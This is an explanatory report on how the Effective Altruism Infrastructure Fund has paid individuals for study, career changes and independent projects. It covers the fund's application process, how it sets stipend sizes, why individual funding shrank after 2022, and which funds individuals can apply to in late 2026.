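# Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund grants to individuals for study, career changes and independent projects

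## What is the fund, and what has it paid individuals to do?

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) uses donations to pay for work meant to strengthen the effective altruism community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members give to charities they judge unusually effective, and many choose their careers by how much good they expect to do. EAIF is one of a few funds run by EA Funds, a grantmaking body within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA also runs events, courses and the movement's online forum.

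EAIF pays for work that might make direct work on causes such as animal welfare or global health more effective, while its sister funds pay for the direct work itself. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* gives the fund's aim as increasing projects' access to "talent, capital, and knowledge". It has funded local groups, fundraising for charities, research into which problems deserve priority, support for people who hope to work on them, and podcasts and books about the movement's ideas.

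The argument for giving this way is that a grant can do more good than donating the same money directly. Barnes (2024), then a guest fund manager, gave a deliberately crude example in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*. If a $1,000 grant leads one person on a $50,000 salary to give 1% of it to highly rated health charities for ten years, the grant has produced $5,000 in donations. Barnes added that such multipliers often need a significant discount. EA Funds itself warns prospective donors that they may prefer their money to help others "with as little ambiguity as possible", which EAIF cannot offer.

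CEA started EA Funds in 2017. The two separated in 2020 and rejoined in mid-2025. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, written by the leaders of both organisations, explains the decision to rejoin. EAIF was called the EA Meta Fund until August 2020. The movement uses "meta" to describe work one step removed from a cause.

Fund managers choose the grants, and most of them have done it part-time. Harri Besceli, one of the managers, wrote in *Brief updates on EAIF* in September 2024 that most of his colleagues spent about five hours a week on the fund, mostly assessing applications. In November 2025 he listed only two managers, himself and Jamie Harris (Besceli 2025). EA Funds began looking for a full-time head of the fund in April 2026, and *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* later listed the job with an August deadline.

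### From application to grant

Applicants fill in an online form, which takes less than an hour, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*. Grants range from $1,000 to $500,000, and people can apply without belonging to an organisation.

Managers first sift applications quickly and desk-reject some of them. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) defines a desk rejection as a refusal without substantive evaluation, because the application is out of scope or clearly below the funding bar (the expected value per dollar that a grant must reach). Managers desk-rejected 77 of 595 applications in 2022, about one in eight. Figures in *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) imply that they desk-rejected 93 of 266 applications between June 2023 and March 2024, more than a third.

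One manager then investigates each remaining application. The investigator may interview the applicant, read their earlier work and write to referees. Barnes listed missing references as one of the less obvious mistakes applicants make, since a manager with no third party to contact can struggle to verify the applicant's claims. Some investigators have been assistant managers, who research applications and write notes for the other managers but have no vote.

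In 2021 the managers then had five days by default to vote by scoring the proposal. It passed if the weighted average of the scores, with the investigator's counted double, cleared a threshold. Usually only about two people voted, and the result usually matched the investigator's recommendation, so grants in that period depended heavily on one person's judgment, checked by a colleague.

A successful vote produces a recommendation, and the grant is paid only after due diligence and a legal review. CEA has handled that stage since the merger. Before then, Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both bodies, handled it.

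In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the first report by a new committee, the fund manager Max Daniel wrote that his most important uncertainty in many decisions was where to set the minimum bar for funding. The committee had made 26 grants from the 58 applications that passed an initial screening. Daniel could imagine a reasonable strategy under which it would have made perhaps fewer than five.

### Study and career exploration

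Managers describe many of their grants in payout reports such as that one. The grants to individuals in these reports have roughly three purposes: study and career exploration, independent projects, and writing or other content.

Some study grants are quite conventional. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists $17,910 for a researcher at an EA-aligned foundation to take a graduate diploma in economics at Birkbeck, because he believed more grounding in the subject would improve his research. The same round included $19,500 for an anonymous applicant to spend three months exploring careers in improving how institutions make decisions. A newcomer to the community received $4,672 for flights and accommodation to visit Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, meet people and look into possible careers.

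Other grants in this group paid for research but were meant mainly to develop the researcher. The largest was $88,557 for a doctoral thesis at Oxford on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. One question the student planned to ask was whether any moral reasons could outweigh the enormous value at stake in the long run. The managers thought more work on such questions would be useful, but they expected the grant's main impact to come from the student's growing skill rather than the thesis.

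Similar reasoning supported a much smaller grant to a new economics graduate, who asked for $5,000 to extend his senior thesis before starting a PhD. The thesis was about charity overfunding. For example, if ten donors each give $50 to a charity that can use only $100, the other $400 does little good. Daniel doubted that this was a significant problem in practice, but he recommended the grant because the sum was low, the application was well executed, and the money might lead a promising young researcher to think longer about how donors coordinate.

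Grants for exploration can also resemble research posts. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *May-August 2021*, described a $20,000 part-time salary over ten months for someone to look into careers and projects that could improve the systems by which science gets done. They wanted better answers to the questions she was studying and wanted the community to have its own expert on them. Career transition grants, which cover living costs while someone retrains, tests options or applies for jobs, are also in this group. The examples in the 2023 and 2024 reports range from $13,200 to about $16,000.

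### Independent projects

Here the applicant proposes a piece of work and the fund pays for the time or the costs. One of the smallest grants, $4,000 in late 2021, paid for a survey of mental health problems that might hold back people in effective altruism. The grantee, working with a professional psychotherapist, was especially interested in executive dysfunction (trouble with planning, starting and finishing tasks) and in the university environment. The survey was meant to describe the problems and explore possible remedies. Depending on the results, the fund might then pay to pilot some of those remedies.

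At the other end of the scale, a $59,000 grant from the last quarter of 2024 paid one person's salary for six months to do prioritisation research and to build a community around reducing extreme pain in humans. Prioritisation research compares problems and possible responses to see where resources would do the most good. EA Funds now features the grant among five "with outstanding outcomes", though the entry gives only its purpose and size. The salary works out at about $9,800 a month, compared with $2,200 a month for a six-month career transition grant in 2023, so the fund evidently has no standard rate for a person's time.

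The grants between these two vary widely. One person received $10,000 to find out whether an emergency fund could let donors recover half of their past donations if they fell into need. Another received $6,656 to spend three months, part-time, examining the cost-effectiveness analyses of the charity evaluator GiveWell and building tools to make such analyses easier. A psychotherapist received $40,365, partly to cover discounts she had already given to clients in the community. The managers also spent $3,900 to replace a community organiser's broken laptop and add a monitor, and said they would write a policy on equipment if many more such requests arrived.

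### Writing, podcasts and video

The managers' reasoning is clearest in content grants, because they can often read or watch something before deciding. In early 2023 the fund gave $12,000 towards a book on scholarship strategies for low-income students, with a chapter on high-impact careers. The author had been a low-income student herself, had won scholarships to leading universities and had almost finished a first draft. Daniel, who investigated the grant, also thought that people from poorer backgrounds were underrepresented in the EA community, and that advice to donate or take career risks appeals less to people without savings. He said he knew of no data on the point.

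The managers worried that the book might push EA opportunities unnaturally on readers who had come for help with college, and they discussed this with the author. They then decided on the grant in two parts, approving the half meant for marketing only after reading an edited draft. EA Funds now lists the published book among the fund's results.

In 2023, the fund gave $35,328 to Hear This Idea, a podcast that interviews researchers about new thinking in effective altruism, for a year of operations support and part-time pay for its two hosts. The audience was modest but had doubled in a year. About a third of listeners were students and the vast majority did not work full-time on EA topics, so the show could still change some careers. The difficulty was that its content and audience overlapped with those of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. People who already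 hear the same ideas there gain less from Hear This Idea, which reduces the grant's counterfactual impact (the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway).

The investigator answered with an estimate that more than 25% of Hear This Idea's listeners did not listen to the 80,000 Hours show. Barnes and Zhang don't explain how the figure was calculated, but it is a modest claim, since it allows for nearly three quarters of the audience to be shared. The investigator's other reasons included a planned series on risks from artificial intelligence and more episodes about building skills. The fund gave the podcast $38,200 in 2021 and a further $6,196.87 in 2024.

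The fund also made content grants that its managers knew might fail. They disagreed at first about a $25,000 grant, mostly to pay an illustrator, for a children's book about human progress. Those with doubts cited the unclear benefits, the long wait before a child's reading could change anything, and the risk to the movement's reputation. Daniel made a rough cost-effectiveness estimate that put the book in the same range as the average activity of 80,000 Hours. He did not take the number seriously, but he thought such an estimate could rule out a bad grant, and this one did not rule out the book. He still saw a significant chance that the author would never finish the book or that few people would notice it.

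The fund also backed video makers despite doubts about their videos. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris, another manager, gave $30,000 to a new YouTube channel, though he thought it would most likely never produce much strong content. Its two creators would at least learn video production skills that other EA projects might use. Three years later the fund paid $7,716 for two animated videos. Its modelling had left managers fairly pessimistic about the videos, but they valued the grant mainly for what they would learn from the result.

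### One person, several headings

These reasons cut across the three kinds. A grant can pay for a thesis as a form of training, or for a video as a way to try out the person making it. The fund's own categories also overlap, because they sort grants by purpose and not by who receives the money. Zhang and colleagues use the heading "Individual Funding" only for money that helps people "develop career capital or explore impactful opportunities", where career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone later on. They tried to give each grant a single heading and used their judgment where several fitted.

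Grants that support one person fall under several categories. A doctor's stipend of about $16,000 for a career change went under Individual Funding, while $7,716 for one person's videos went under EA Content. A philosopher's $6,050 teaching buyout, which frees an academic from a course to do other work, went under Research, and the legal recipient was his university. Stipends for people who organise local groups generally count as funding for groups. A grant to an organisation can also amount to one person's stipend, as when a $93,000 grant to Effective Altruism Australia in 2024 supported the pay of its first salaried chief executive.

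The Individual Funding category leaves out some grants to individuals, so it understates how much the fund gives them. Besceli put the category at $9,000 in 2024, about 1% of that year's grants. The $59,000 salary for work on extreme pain, which EA Funds dates to the same year, is more than six times that amount and must have been counted under another heading, probably research or community building. The 2024 payout report is even less clear. Its spending summary has no line for Individual Funding, although the doctor's stipend appears under that label further down, and the summary's lines add up to about $90,000 less than the stated total.

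## Why pay for one person's career change, and how does the fund choose?

A career transition grant may produce nothing except a person in a different job, so the case for making one depends almost entirely on what that person does years later. This makes it harder to assess than a grant for a podcast or book, where a fund manager can at least check that the episodes or manuscript exist.

People in the movement use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps by which someone discovers a field, learns its skills and finds a job in it. Max Daniel, who became EAIF's chair in 2021 and had stepped down by the time Barnes and Zhang published their report, argued in it that money can help at one point in the pipeline, the gap between jobs. Someone who leaves a marketing job hoping to work on pandemic preparedness needs a wage soon, and the quickest offers will probably be for more marketing. With a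 few months of living costs covered, they can learn new skills, meet people in the field and try more than one path before choosing. Daniel noted that moving sideways between industries can take a while, especially if few people have made the same move.

If the search leads to a better choice, the benefit recurs every year of the person's career. A $13,200 grant spread over a forty-year career costs $330 a year, so even a modest improvement in how much good the person does could justify it. But the grantee might have found the same job without the grant, by living on savings or applying in the evenings, and the new career may be no better than the old one. The argument therefore supports no stronger claim than Daniel's, that such grants are "potentially high-leverage".

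In 2021 the managers also had reason to accept a low chance of success, because they thought good applications were scarcer than money. In a question-and-answer session on the movement's forum that June, someone asked how to divide the credit for a typical grant. Jonas Vollmer, then executive director of EA Funds, gave 75% to the grantee, 10% to the grantmakers, 8% to the donors and 7% to everyone else involved. He said he was making the numbers up, but he reasoned that the fund had plenty of money and too few promising applications. Michelle Hutchinson, another manager, thought the movement's wealth had grown faster than its understanding of how to use it, so she was inclined to fund projects and see how they went.

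In spring 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) held around $2.3 million and expected to find $3–6 million of valuable grants during the year. Its median guess was that it could use $500,000 more than it was likely to receive. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *EA Infrastructure Fund*, reported in December that they had "functionally spent down" the money. They were confident they could raise more and kept applications open. They also thought that getting more applications for highly valuable projects would do more good than spending extra time on existing applications.

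By mid-2023 the fund was seriously short of money. By December 2024 it no longer was, according to *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* (Harris, 2024). This matters for career grants because a long shot takes the place of another grant when money is scarce, whereas little is lost by funding one with money that would otherwise sit unused.

### What the managers look for

Even in 2021 the managers turned people down, often for reasons other than cost. Buck Shlegeris, for example, usually refused people who wanted a salary to research a question but would probably do it badly. His main reason was that he thought it unhealthy for the movement to pay people "to flail around unsuccessfully". He preferred that people get funding to try research very hard for a while and then, if it went badly, make a clean break and do something else useful.

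Daniel said he wanted to know which causes and broad types of career applicants for career transition grants had in mind, how they were thinking about these options, how well they might do in those careers, and what difference the money would make to their plans. He cared about their thinking because it was relevant to whether they would be able and motivated to find good opportunities within their field later. That seems sensible, since a plan may change early in a grant but the applicant will still need the judgment behind it.

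EAIF applicants did not need previous work experience in effective altruism, a highly specific plan or any particular level of seniority. The Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund that mostly supported work on AI risk, was stricter and required applicants to show evidence of the skills their proposed work or study needed (*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, 2023). In late 2024 Harris described a strong EAIF application as a promising, cost-effective idea plus evidence that the applicant could carry it out. That description suits a project better than a career change. Someone who wants six months to choose between three careers would probably meet Daniel's criteria more easily.

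The fund set a higher bar for university degrees. In 2022, a reader of the late-2021 report by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues asked about funding for graduate school. The reply strongly encouraged people to apply for career transitions in general, but was cautious about degrees because they need funding for a long time, often mainly for a credential, and because strong students can often win scholarships elsewhere. The fund had still paid for some degrees.

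Daniel also warned applicants that many people find it hard to work with little outside structure or accountability, and suggested that they think about the settings in which they had done well or struggled before. His criteria were generous to applicants without a detailed plan, and this warning applies most to them. He added that people may learn more efficiently in a job, or on a structured course such as a coding bootcamp, than by studying alone with little mentoring.

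The managers seem to have become more cautious with experience. In the January 2024 question session run by Barnes, Caleb Parikh, then the fund's interim chair, said that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience. He thought it was sometimes worth steering an applicant towards a job at an established organisation even when their application was good enough to fund. He said that grants have many downsides applicants may not be considering, and that he had become more willing to be "a bit more paternalistic" about them.

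### Two career transition grants

The report by Barnes and Zhang describes two grants of rather different kinds. The first was $13,200 for six months. The recipient was early in their career, had already done work related to effective altruism, and was choosing between research, policy and entrepreneurship. The grant was meant to help them make a better-informed choice and prepare strong applications for their next step. Daniel used most of the entry to explain his general view of such grants and didn't say which path the grantee took.

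The second grant was $15,500, also for six months, to help someone move from a PhD to a more impactful career in biosecurity, which aims to prevent dangerous outbreaks, natural or deliberate. The applicant had an emergency shortfall and needed an answer quickly. Barnes, then an assistant manager, investigated but didn't have time to form a strong view of the applicant himself, so he relied mostly on experts in the field. Every expert he contacted gave a very strong reference and was keen to see the applicant supported. They also thought a grant at that moment could make a big difference, given the applicant's circumstances.

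Barnes was sceptical at first, but the references persuaded him. His main doubt was that career transitions can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for most of the value, and he expected relatively few to seem worth funding in hindsight.

The grantee reached the final round for three biosecurity roles, each of which included a work trial (sample work for the employer). They also looked into options in their own region, where effective altruism had little presence, and talked to several knowledgeable people in the field. They then decided to go back and finish the PhD. They had spent $10,000 and planned to return the remaining $5,500.

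The grant failed at its stated purpose, since the person did not move into a new career, but that alone doesn't show the money was wasted. It seems fairer to call the grant a cheap test, which was worth paying for because it could have come out differently. The grantee reached three final rounds, which suggests that the referees were right about the applicant's ability, and returned to the PhD knowing much more about the alternatives.

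The result of the test is still unclear. The grantee may have turned down offers, or three employers may have turned down the grantee, and those outcomes would mean different things for the next applicant with similar references. Judging grants this generously also carries a risk, because if a new job counts as a success and a return to the old path counts as useful information, no career grant can fail. Managers can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they expect to happen. Shlegeris said in the 2021 EA Infrastructure Fund session that he normally didn't, because turning his hopes for a grant into precise forecasts was "hard and scary". Michael Aird, a guest manager that year, did make forecasts for most of his grants and planned to check them later.

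### What does one more career cost?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on things the managers have to guess. The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the size of the grant:

cost per added career = grant ÷ (chance of success × share of successes due to the grant)

Suppose a $13,200 grant has a 30% chance of moving the grantee into a substantially better career, and half of such moves would not have happened without the money. The grant then has a 15% chance of causing a move, so each additional move costs $88,000 on average. If the chance of a move is 10% instead of 30%, the cost rises to $264,000. Either amount could be a good or poor use of money, depending on how much good the career change does.

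The fund can learn something about the chance of success by asking grantees what happened. Barnes said in 2024 that it asked them to fill in a short form after six months, which is probably too early to judge a career. The share of that success due to the grant is much harder to observe, because nobody sees what the same person would have done without the money. Applicants can say what they would have done, but they have a reason to call the grant decisive. If the chance of success stays at 30% and the share due to the grant falls from 90% to 10%, the cost per added career rises from about $49,000 to $440,000.

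Managers could roughly estimate a grant's effect by following the people they narrowly reject. If 30% of grantees and 15% of similar rejected applicants changed careers successfully, about half of the grantees' successes would be due to the grant. Without such a comparison, a fund that picks impressive people can easily overestimate its effect, because the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed with or without a grant. The biosecurity grantee's excellent references raised the expected chance of success but may have lowered the grant's expected effect on it, although the emergency shortfall suggests that the money did make a difference.

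The formula also leaves out the grantee's time. Someone who spends six months exploring may be giving up six months of useful work. Vollmer included this kind of loss when he estimated in 2021 that 5–20% of the applications that got past desk rejection would make the world worse if funded.

A further difficulty is that outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few added careers are worth far more than the rest. If nine in ten were worth one unit of good and the tenth were worth 91, the average would be ten units. At the less hopeful odds above, the fund would need to make 20 grants, costing $264,000, to expect one added career, and it would have only about a 10% chance of getting at least one of the very valuable ones. Most batches of 20 would therefore look much worse than the true average, while a lucky batch would look far better. The managers can learn very little from one disappointing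 case, such as the biosecurity grant, about whether to make more grants.

The managers expected results to vary widely between grants. Shlegeris expected more than half of his impact to come from the quarter of grants he thought best when he made them. Daniel's quick guess was that an observer who knew everything would judge nearly half of all grants slightly harmful or worse, but he expected the grants as a whole to be clearly positive because the gains would be larger than the losses. He said he had an explicit distribution of outcomes in mind for fewer than one in ten grants.

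### Why do stipends differ so much?

Managers control only one term in the formula, the size of the grant, and it has varied widely. The grants in this table come from the reports by Daniel and colleagues and by Barnes and Zhang. EAIF referred the first two grants to private funders and funded the rest itself.

| Purpose | Amount | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a very large new project to launch | $55,000 | 3 months | $18,300 |
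| Take a gap year to lead and explore movement projects | $68,000 | 9 months | $7,600 |
| Explore careers in institutional decision-making | $19,500 | 3 months | $6,500 |
| Move from a PhD into biosecurity | $15,500 | 6 months | $2,600 |
| Choose between research, policy and entrepreneurship | $13,200 | 6 months | $2,200 |
| Examine charity cost-effectiveness analyses, part-time | $6,656 | 3 months | $2,200 |

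The reader who asked about graduate school in 2022 had also noticed such gaps, with some people receiving more than $50,000 for a few months and others far less for a year. A fund manager replied that some grants covered part-time work, and that grantees differed in experience and local cost of living. The manager also conceded that inconsistent grant sizes were "a known weakness of our process", which the fund hoped to fix with a compensation policy. In the meantime, grantees who felt underpaid were invited to ask for more. The manager could recall only one such request, and the fund had quickly agreed that the original grant was too small.

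Location alone can make a large difference to the size of a grant. *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* gives fictional examples based on real grants. One is $12,000 for six months' stipend and expenses for a national coordinator in Colombia ($2,000 a month). Another is a $45,000 stipend over nine months for an organiser in a US technology hub ($5,000 a month).

To explain how it sets grant amounts, EAIF refers readers to an appendix that Parikh wrote for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. A manager first estimates what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they plan to live, then compares the request with 70% of that figure. If the two are close, the applicant gets what they asked for. If they are far apart, the manager considers an adjustment based on factors such as the applicant's track record. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then review the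 amount.

Someone who could earn $100,000 a year in industry would thus get about $35,000 for six months. Parikh wanted people to be able to move into useful work without a huge sacrifice, but he also wanted to save the fund money and deter applicants who were only after the pay. Grantees also have to cover costs an employer would normally pay, such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the sister fund, thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover them.

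One reader asked why the benchmark was industry pay when many grantees did academic research. Another answered that part of a professor's compensation is prestige and job security, which a fund can't offer. But the benchmark means that two people exploring the same new career can receive very different sums because of what they could have earned in their old ones. Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year at AI labs. The $13,200 grant works out at $26,400 a year, or 70% of a salary of about $37,700. Either that applicant lived somewhere cheap or asked for little, or the managers were covering basic living costs instead of applying the rule.

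People who request small grants are likely to receive small grants under this method, since Parikh said managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Higher pay may attract people with better prospects, but by the formula above, a $55,000 grant must be about four times as likely to add a career as a $13,200 grant to cost the same per added career.

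## How did individual funding shrink, and where can people apply now?

In 2022 the fund received 595 applications for a total of $77.8 million. Its managers recommended grants for 264 of them, about half of those they evaluated in full. By 2024 the fund was making 40 grants a year. The figures in the first two rows of this table come from Barnes and Zhang, and those in the third come from Zhang and colleagues. The success rate excludes desk rejections.

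| Period | Applications | Fully evaluated | Recommended | Success rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 595 | 518 | 264 | 51% | $11.27M |
| January to early June 2023 | 280 | 194 | 83 | 43% | $2.08M |
| Mid-June 2023 to March 2024 | 266 | 173 | 49 | 28.3% | $1.70M |

The managers were still evaluating another 34 applications when Barnes and Zhang compiled the 2023 figures.

Applicants' chances fell by more than the success rates show, because those rates exclude the growing share of applications that managers rejected without a full review. Counting those rejections, about 44% of applicants succeeded in 2022, 34% in early 2023 and 18% in the last period. Applications also fell, from about 50 a month in 2022 to 28 a month after mid-June 2023. The average request had already fallen from about $131,000 in 2022 to $61,000 in early 2023.

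Measuring the decline from 2022 exaggerates it because the amount recommended that year was unusually high. That amount, $11.27 million, equals about 60% of everything the fund gave between the start of 2020 and late 2023. The success rate in 2022 was less unusual. In the spring 2021 round, the fund decided to support 25 of the 58 applications it evaluated in full, or 43%, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more*.

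None of these figures separates individuals from organisations, but Besceli's breakdown of the $1.4 million granted in 2024 comes closer. The largest categories were services and infrastructure ($414,210), local and university groups ($375,700) and research ($249,811). Content received $154,800, fundraising for effective charities $134,488, and community building for particular causes or career paths $86,574. Individual Funding received $9,000, or 0.6% of the total, which Besceli gives as 1%.

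The category's total for 2024 could easily be a single grant. The two career transition grants that Barnes and Zhang describe, both from the first half of 2023, come to $28,700, more than three times that total. The fund hasn't published the category's total for any year before 2024, so comparisons like this are the best evidence that the category shrank.

By November, the fund had made 34 grants in 2025, worth $2.4 million in total, and Besceli said the breakdown was similar. If the share was exactly the same, Individual Funding received about $15,000. The average grant had roughly doubled, from $36,000 to $71,000.

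These numbers don't show how much money went to individuals, because the other categories include stipends too. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025. Users can filter them by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by whether the recipient is a person or an organisation. Counting the grants to individuals would require downloading the list and sorting it by hand, and anonymous grants would leave gaps. Eight of the 41 grantees paid between June 2023 and March 2024 asked for anonymity, and they received 38% of the money.

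### Was the fund short of money?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and donations to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) declined over the following months. FTX's founders had been among the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, had supplied more than 80% of the fund's money in 2022.

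In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it and Coefficient Giving would become more independent of each other, partly so that small projects would rely less on a single funder. Coefficient Giving replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match, adding $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for EAIF. EA Funds thought EAIF could find $800,000 of worthwhile grants a month but would raise only about $200,000, even with the match.

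The fund's managers seem to have spent roughly what they expected to receive. Between mid-June 2023 and March 2024 they recommended about $179,000 in grants a month, less than a fifth of the 2022 rate. Donors then gave more than EA Funds had forecast. By May 2024 the fund had raised about $3.2 million in nine months, including matching funds, and held about $2.3 million in reserve.

In November 2024 the EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) reported $3.3 million in available funds, expected its grants for the year to total about $1.4 million, and said more funding "wouldn't change our immediate grantmaking decisions". So a shortage of money can't explain why Individual Funding received so little that year. The managers could have made another hundred grants of $13,200 and still had almost $2 million left.

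The fund's managers had kept a higher funding bar than in earlier years, though, and said they would probably refuse some projects that the fund had once supported. They were quite uncertain about where the bar should be and thought they might lower it. A higher bar could well have made career grants harder to get, but the managers didn't say which kinds of project they had in mind.

The fund had also done little to seek out applicants. It later spent less than a week of full-time work contacting promising people, writing a forum post and running a workshop. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained*, from May 2025, gives one example of an applicant who came through this outreach, the founder of Ark Philanthropy, a new organisation advising very wealthy donors. Ark Philanthropy received $280,265.

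By then money was tight again, partly because Coefficient Giving had stepped back from some areas and more organisations were turning to EAIF. One of them received $393,510. That grant and Ark's together equal more than a quarter of the $2.4 million reported that November, which helps explain why the average grant grew. The managers said they had raised their funding standard only slightly, so the shortage probably changed who applied more than it changed the standard.

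### The change of scope

In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) proposed narrowing the fund to research that compares causes, communities built around the movement's general principles, and tools that help with either. People working on a single cause would apply to a fund that specialised in it.

Parikh thought the fund's goal had become confused, which made it hard for him to judge its performance and for donors to know what they were supporting. Managers also kept running into "thorny philosophical questions". One, which career grants raise directly, was how to compare a career spent on present-day problems with a career meant to improve the distant future.

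A fictional application the fund published helps separate the effect of scope from the effect of money. In October 2023, *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* sorted 15 invented grants by how much the fund would need to raise before making them. One gave a very promising biology PhD student $6,000 to attend a one-month programme at a US think tank on how intelligence agencies monitor risks such as biological threats. It was in the top tier with a $25,000 podcast grant, which meant the fund might make both even with only $100,000 for the next six months.

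Two months later, Parikh and Zhang went through most of the same list to show how their plan would work. The podcast was still in scope, but the student's grant no longer was, although the student's ability and the programme's cost hadn't changed. The grant had been among the highest priorities for funding when money was scarcest. It was the only one of the 15 that paid for a person's own training, and one reader of the October post had already been surprised to see it under EAIF instead of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

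The plan still allowed some grants to individuals, such as a $12,000 stipend for a national community coordinator. But all three of the hypothetical grants that Parikh and Zhang ruled out would have supported one person. Two were for a fundraiser starting a donation website for global health charities and an organiser running programmes for biomedical engineers. A rule about causes will exclude many career changes, because most people retrain for a particular field. It also affects smaller requests. The third grant was travel money for students going to a conference on alternative proteins, which the plan ruled out even though the fund's definition of Individual Funding includes paying for someone to attend a relevant conference.

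The timing suggests that the shortage of money mattered more in 2023 and the change of scope mattered more in 2024. Parikh and Zhang published their plan in December 2023 and meant to begin a trial in the second quarter of 2024, but the success rate had fallen well before then. In 2024, the fund had money to spare.

The managers kept the narrower focus, and Harri Besceli wrote in September 2024 that they were happy with it. In December, Harris invited applications from people who had spent a few years in the movement, knew its faults and wanted to work on one of them. He also welcomed requests below $10,000. Recent grantees included Yi-Yang Chua, who was exploring eight community health projects, and André Ferretti, who had launched a tool for practising forecasts. Individuals could still get money, but they had a better chance with a project that served the community than with a plan to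 retrain.

It is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributed without application numbers by type. The $9,000 might represent one grant from two applications or one from fifty. If people stopped applying for career grants after reading the plan, the managers may have been as willing as before to fund the few who remained eligible, but if people kept applying, the managers must have rejected many more of them. Yearly counts of career applications and grants from 2022 onwards would resolve most of this uncertainty.

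### Where can individuals apply in late 2026?

EAIF itself remains open to individuals. EA Funds' general application page invites "people, projects, non-profits and institutions", and the terms published in January 2026 set no deadline. But the fund's page on the EA Funds site is confusing about scope. In mid-November 2026 it still listed recruiting talented people among the fund's aims and covered projects in animal welfare, global wellbeing and longtermism.

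That page doesn't reflect the principles-first plan. It is more likely to be out of date than a sign that the fund has widened its scope again, since Harris had already said in December 2024 that the website needed "a bit of a revamp". Someone who wants time to choose between causes probably has a better case at EAIF than someone who has already settled on one. Harris advised people who were unsure to apply anyway.

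Parikh and Zhang had pointed people working on a particular cause to the sister funds, including the LTFF for global catastrophic risks. The LTFF is now closing. In August 2026, EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the fund's managers were stepping back and would spend its remaining money. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to help start a successor.

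Much of the larger sum was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same applications. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give them. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Individuals can apply without charitable status. The LTFF passed on applications from people who had agreed to share them, so those applicants did not have to apply again. The organisers planned a round about every three months. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round is complete and invites new applications.

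The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 with a new full-time team. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically makes grants below $150,000. Most of its money will go to technical AI safety, AI governance and supporting work such as forecasting. Its stated priority is people starting something new, so an applicant with a pilot project seems a closer fit than one who wants six months to study. The team has not yet promised a response time. It plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

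The new fund covers biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, so the invented biology student's programme on monitoring biological threats in general would probably not qualify. In under three years, the student would have gone from the top of EAIF's list to outside the scope of both EAIF and the fund that replaced the LTFF.

Coefficient Giving is a better option for that student, and for many people who might once have asked EAIF for a career transition grant. Max Daniel was already suggesting its early-career programme to such applicants in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage who want to reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. The funder is especially interested in risks from AI and biology.

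The programme covers graduate degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and periods of career exploration. Its examples include a management consultant who spends three months applying for jobs and looking for ways to use their skills on catastrophic risks, and a software engineer studying for information security certificates.

The application asks for a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV, any university transcripts and answers to a few further questions. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks and can sometimes move faster if an applicant explains the urgency. It may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report other income they receive during the grant, which can change the size of their grant.

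In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said that for the next several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, but would still make the final decisions itself. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed the programme as open in mid-November. BlueDot also has its own grants for people moving into full-time AI safety work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Program Lead, Career Transition Grants* describes a programme that combines money with mentoring.

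People outside these fields have fewer choices. Those working on animal welfare can apply to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, but funding for global health work is harder to find. When the principles-first plan appeared, a reader objected that the Global Health and Development Fund made larger grants to established organisations and did not accept applications. A member of the EA Funds team agreed that this was the most important short-term problem with the new scope. In spring 2026 EA Funds still relied on GiveWell to recommend that fund's grants, and said exploring other approaches was not its most immediate priority.

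### Who will decide what EAIF funds next?

The same spring announcement opened the search for a full-time Head of EAIF, who would decide which types of grants and grantees the fund should prioritise. The first deadline was 22 April. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) later advertised the job again, with applications open until 10 August, so the first round probably did not produce an appointment.

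According to the second advertisement, the new head should seek out good applications and, where appropriate, encourage "promising individuals to pursue projects EAIF could fund". The advertisement also lists areas that would probably go without support without EAIF, including communication about the movement's principles, research comparing causes, and smaller or early-stage projects. Career transitions are not on the list, although the head would have considerable freedom to change the fund's direction.

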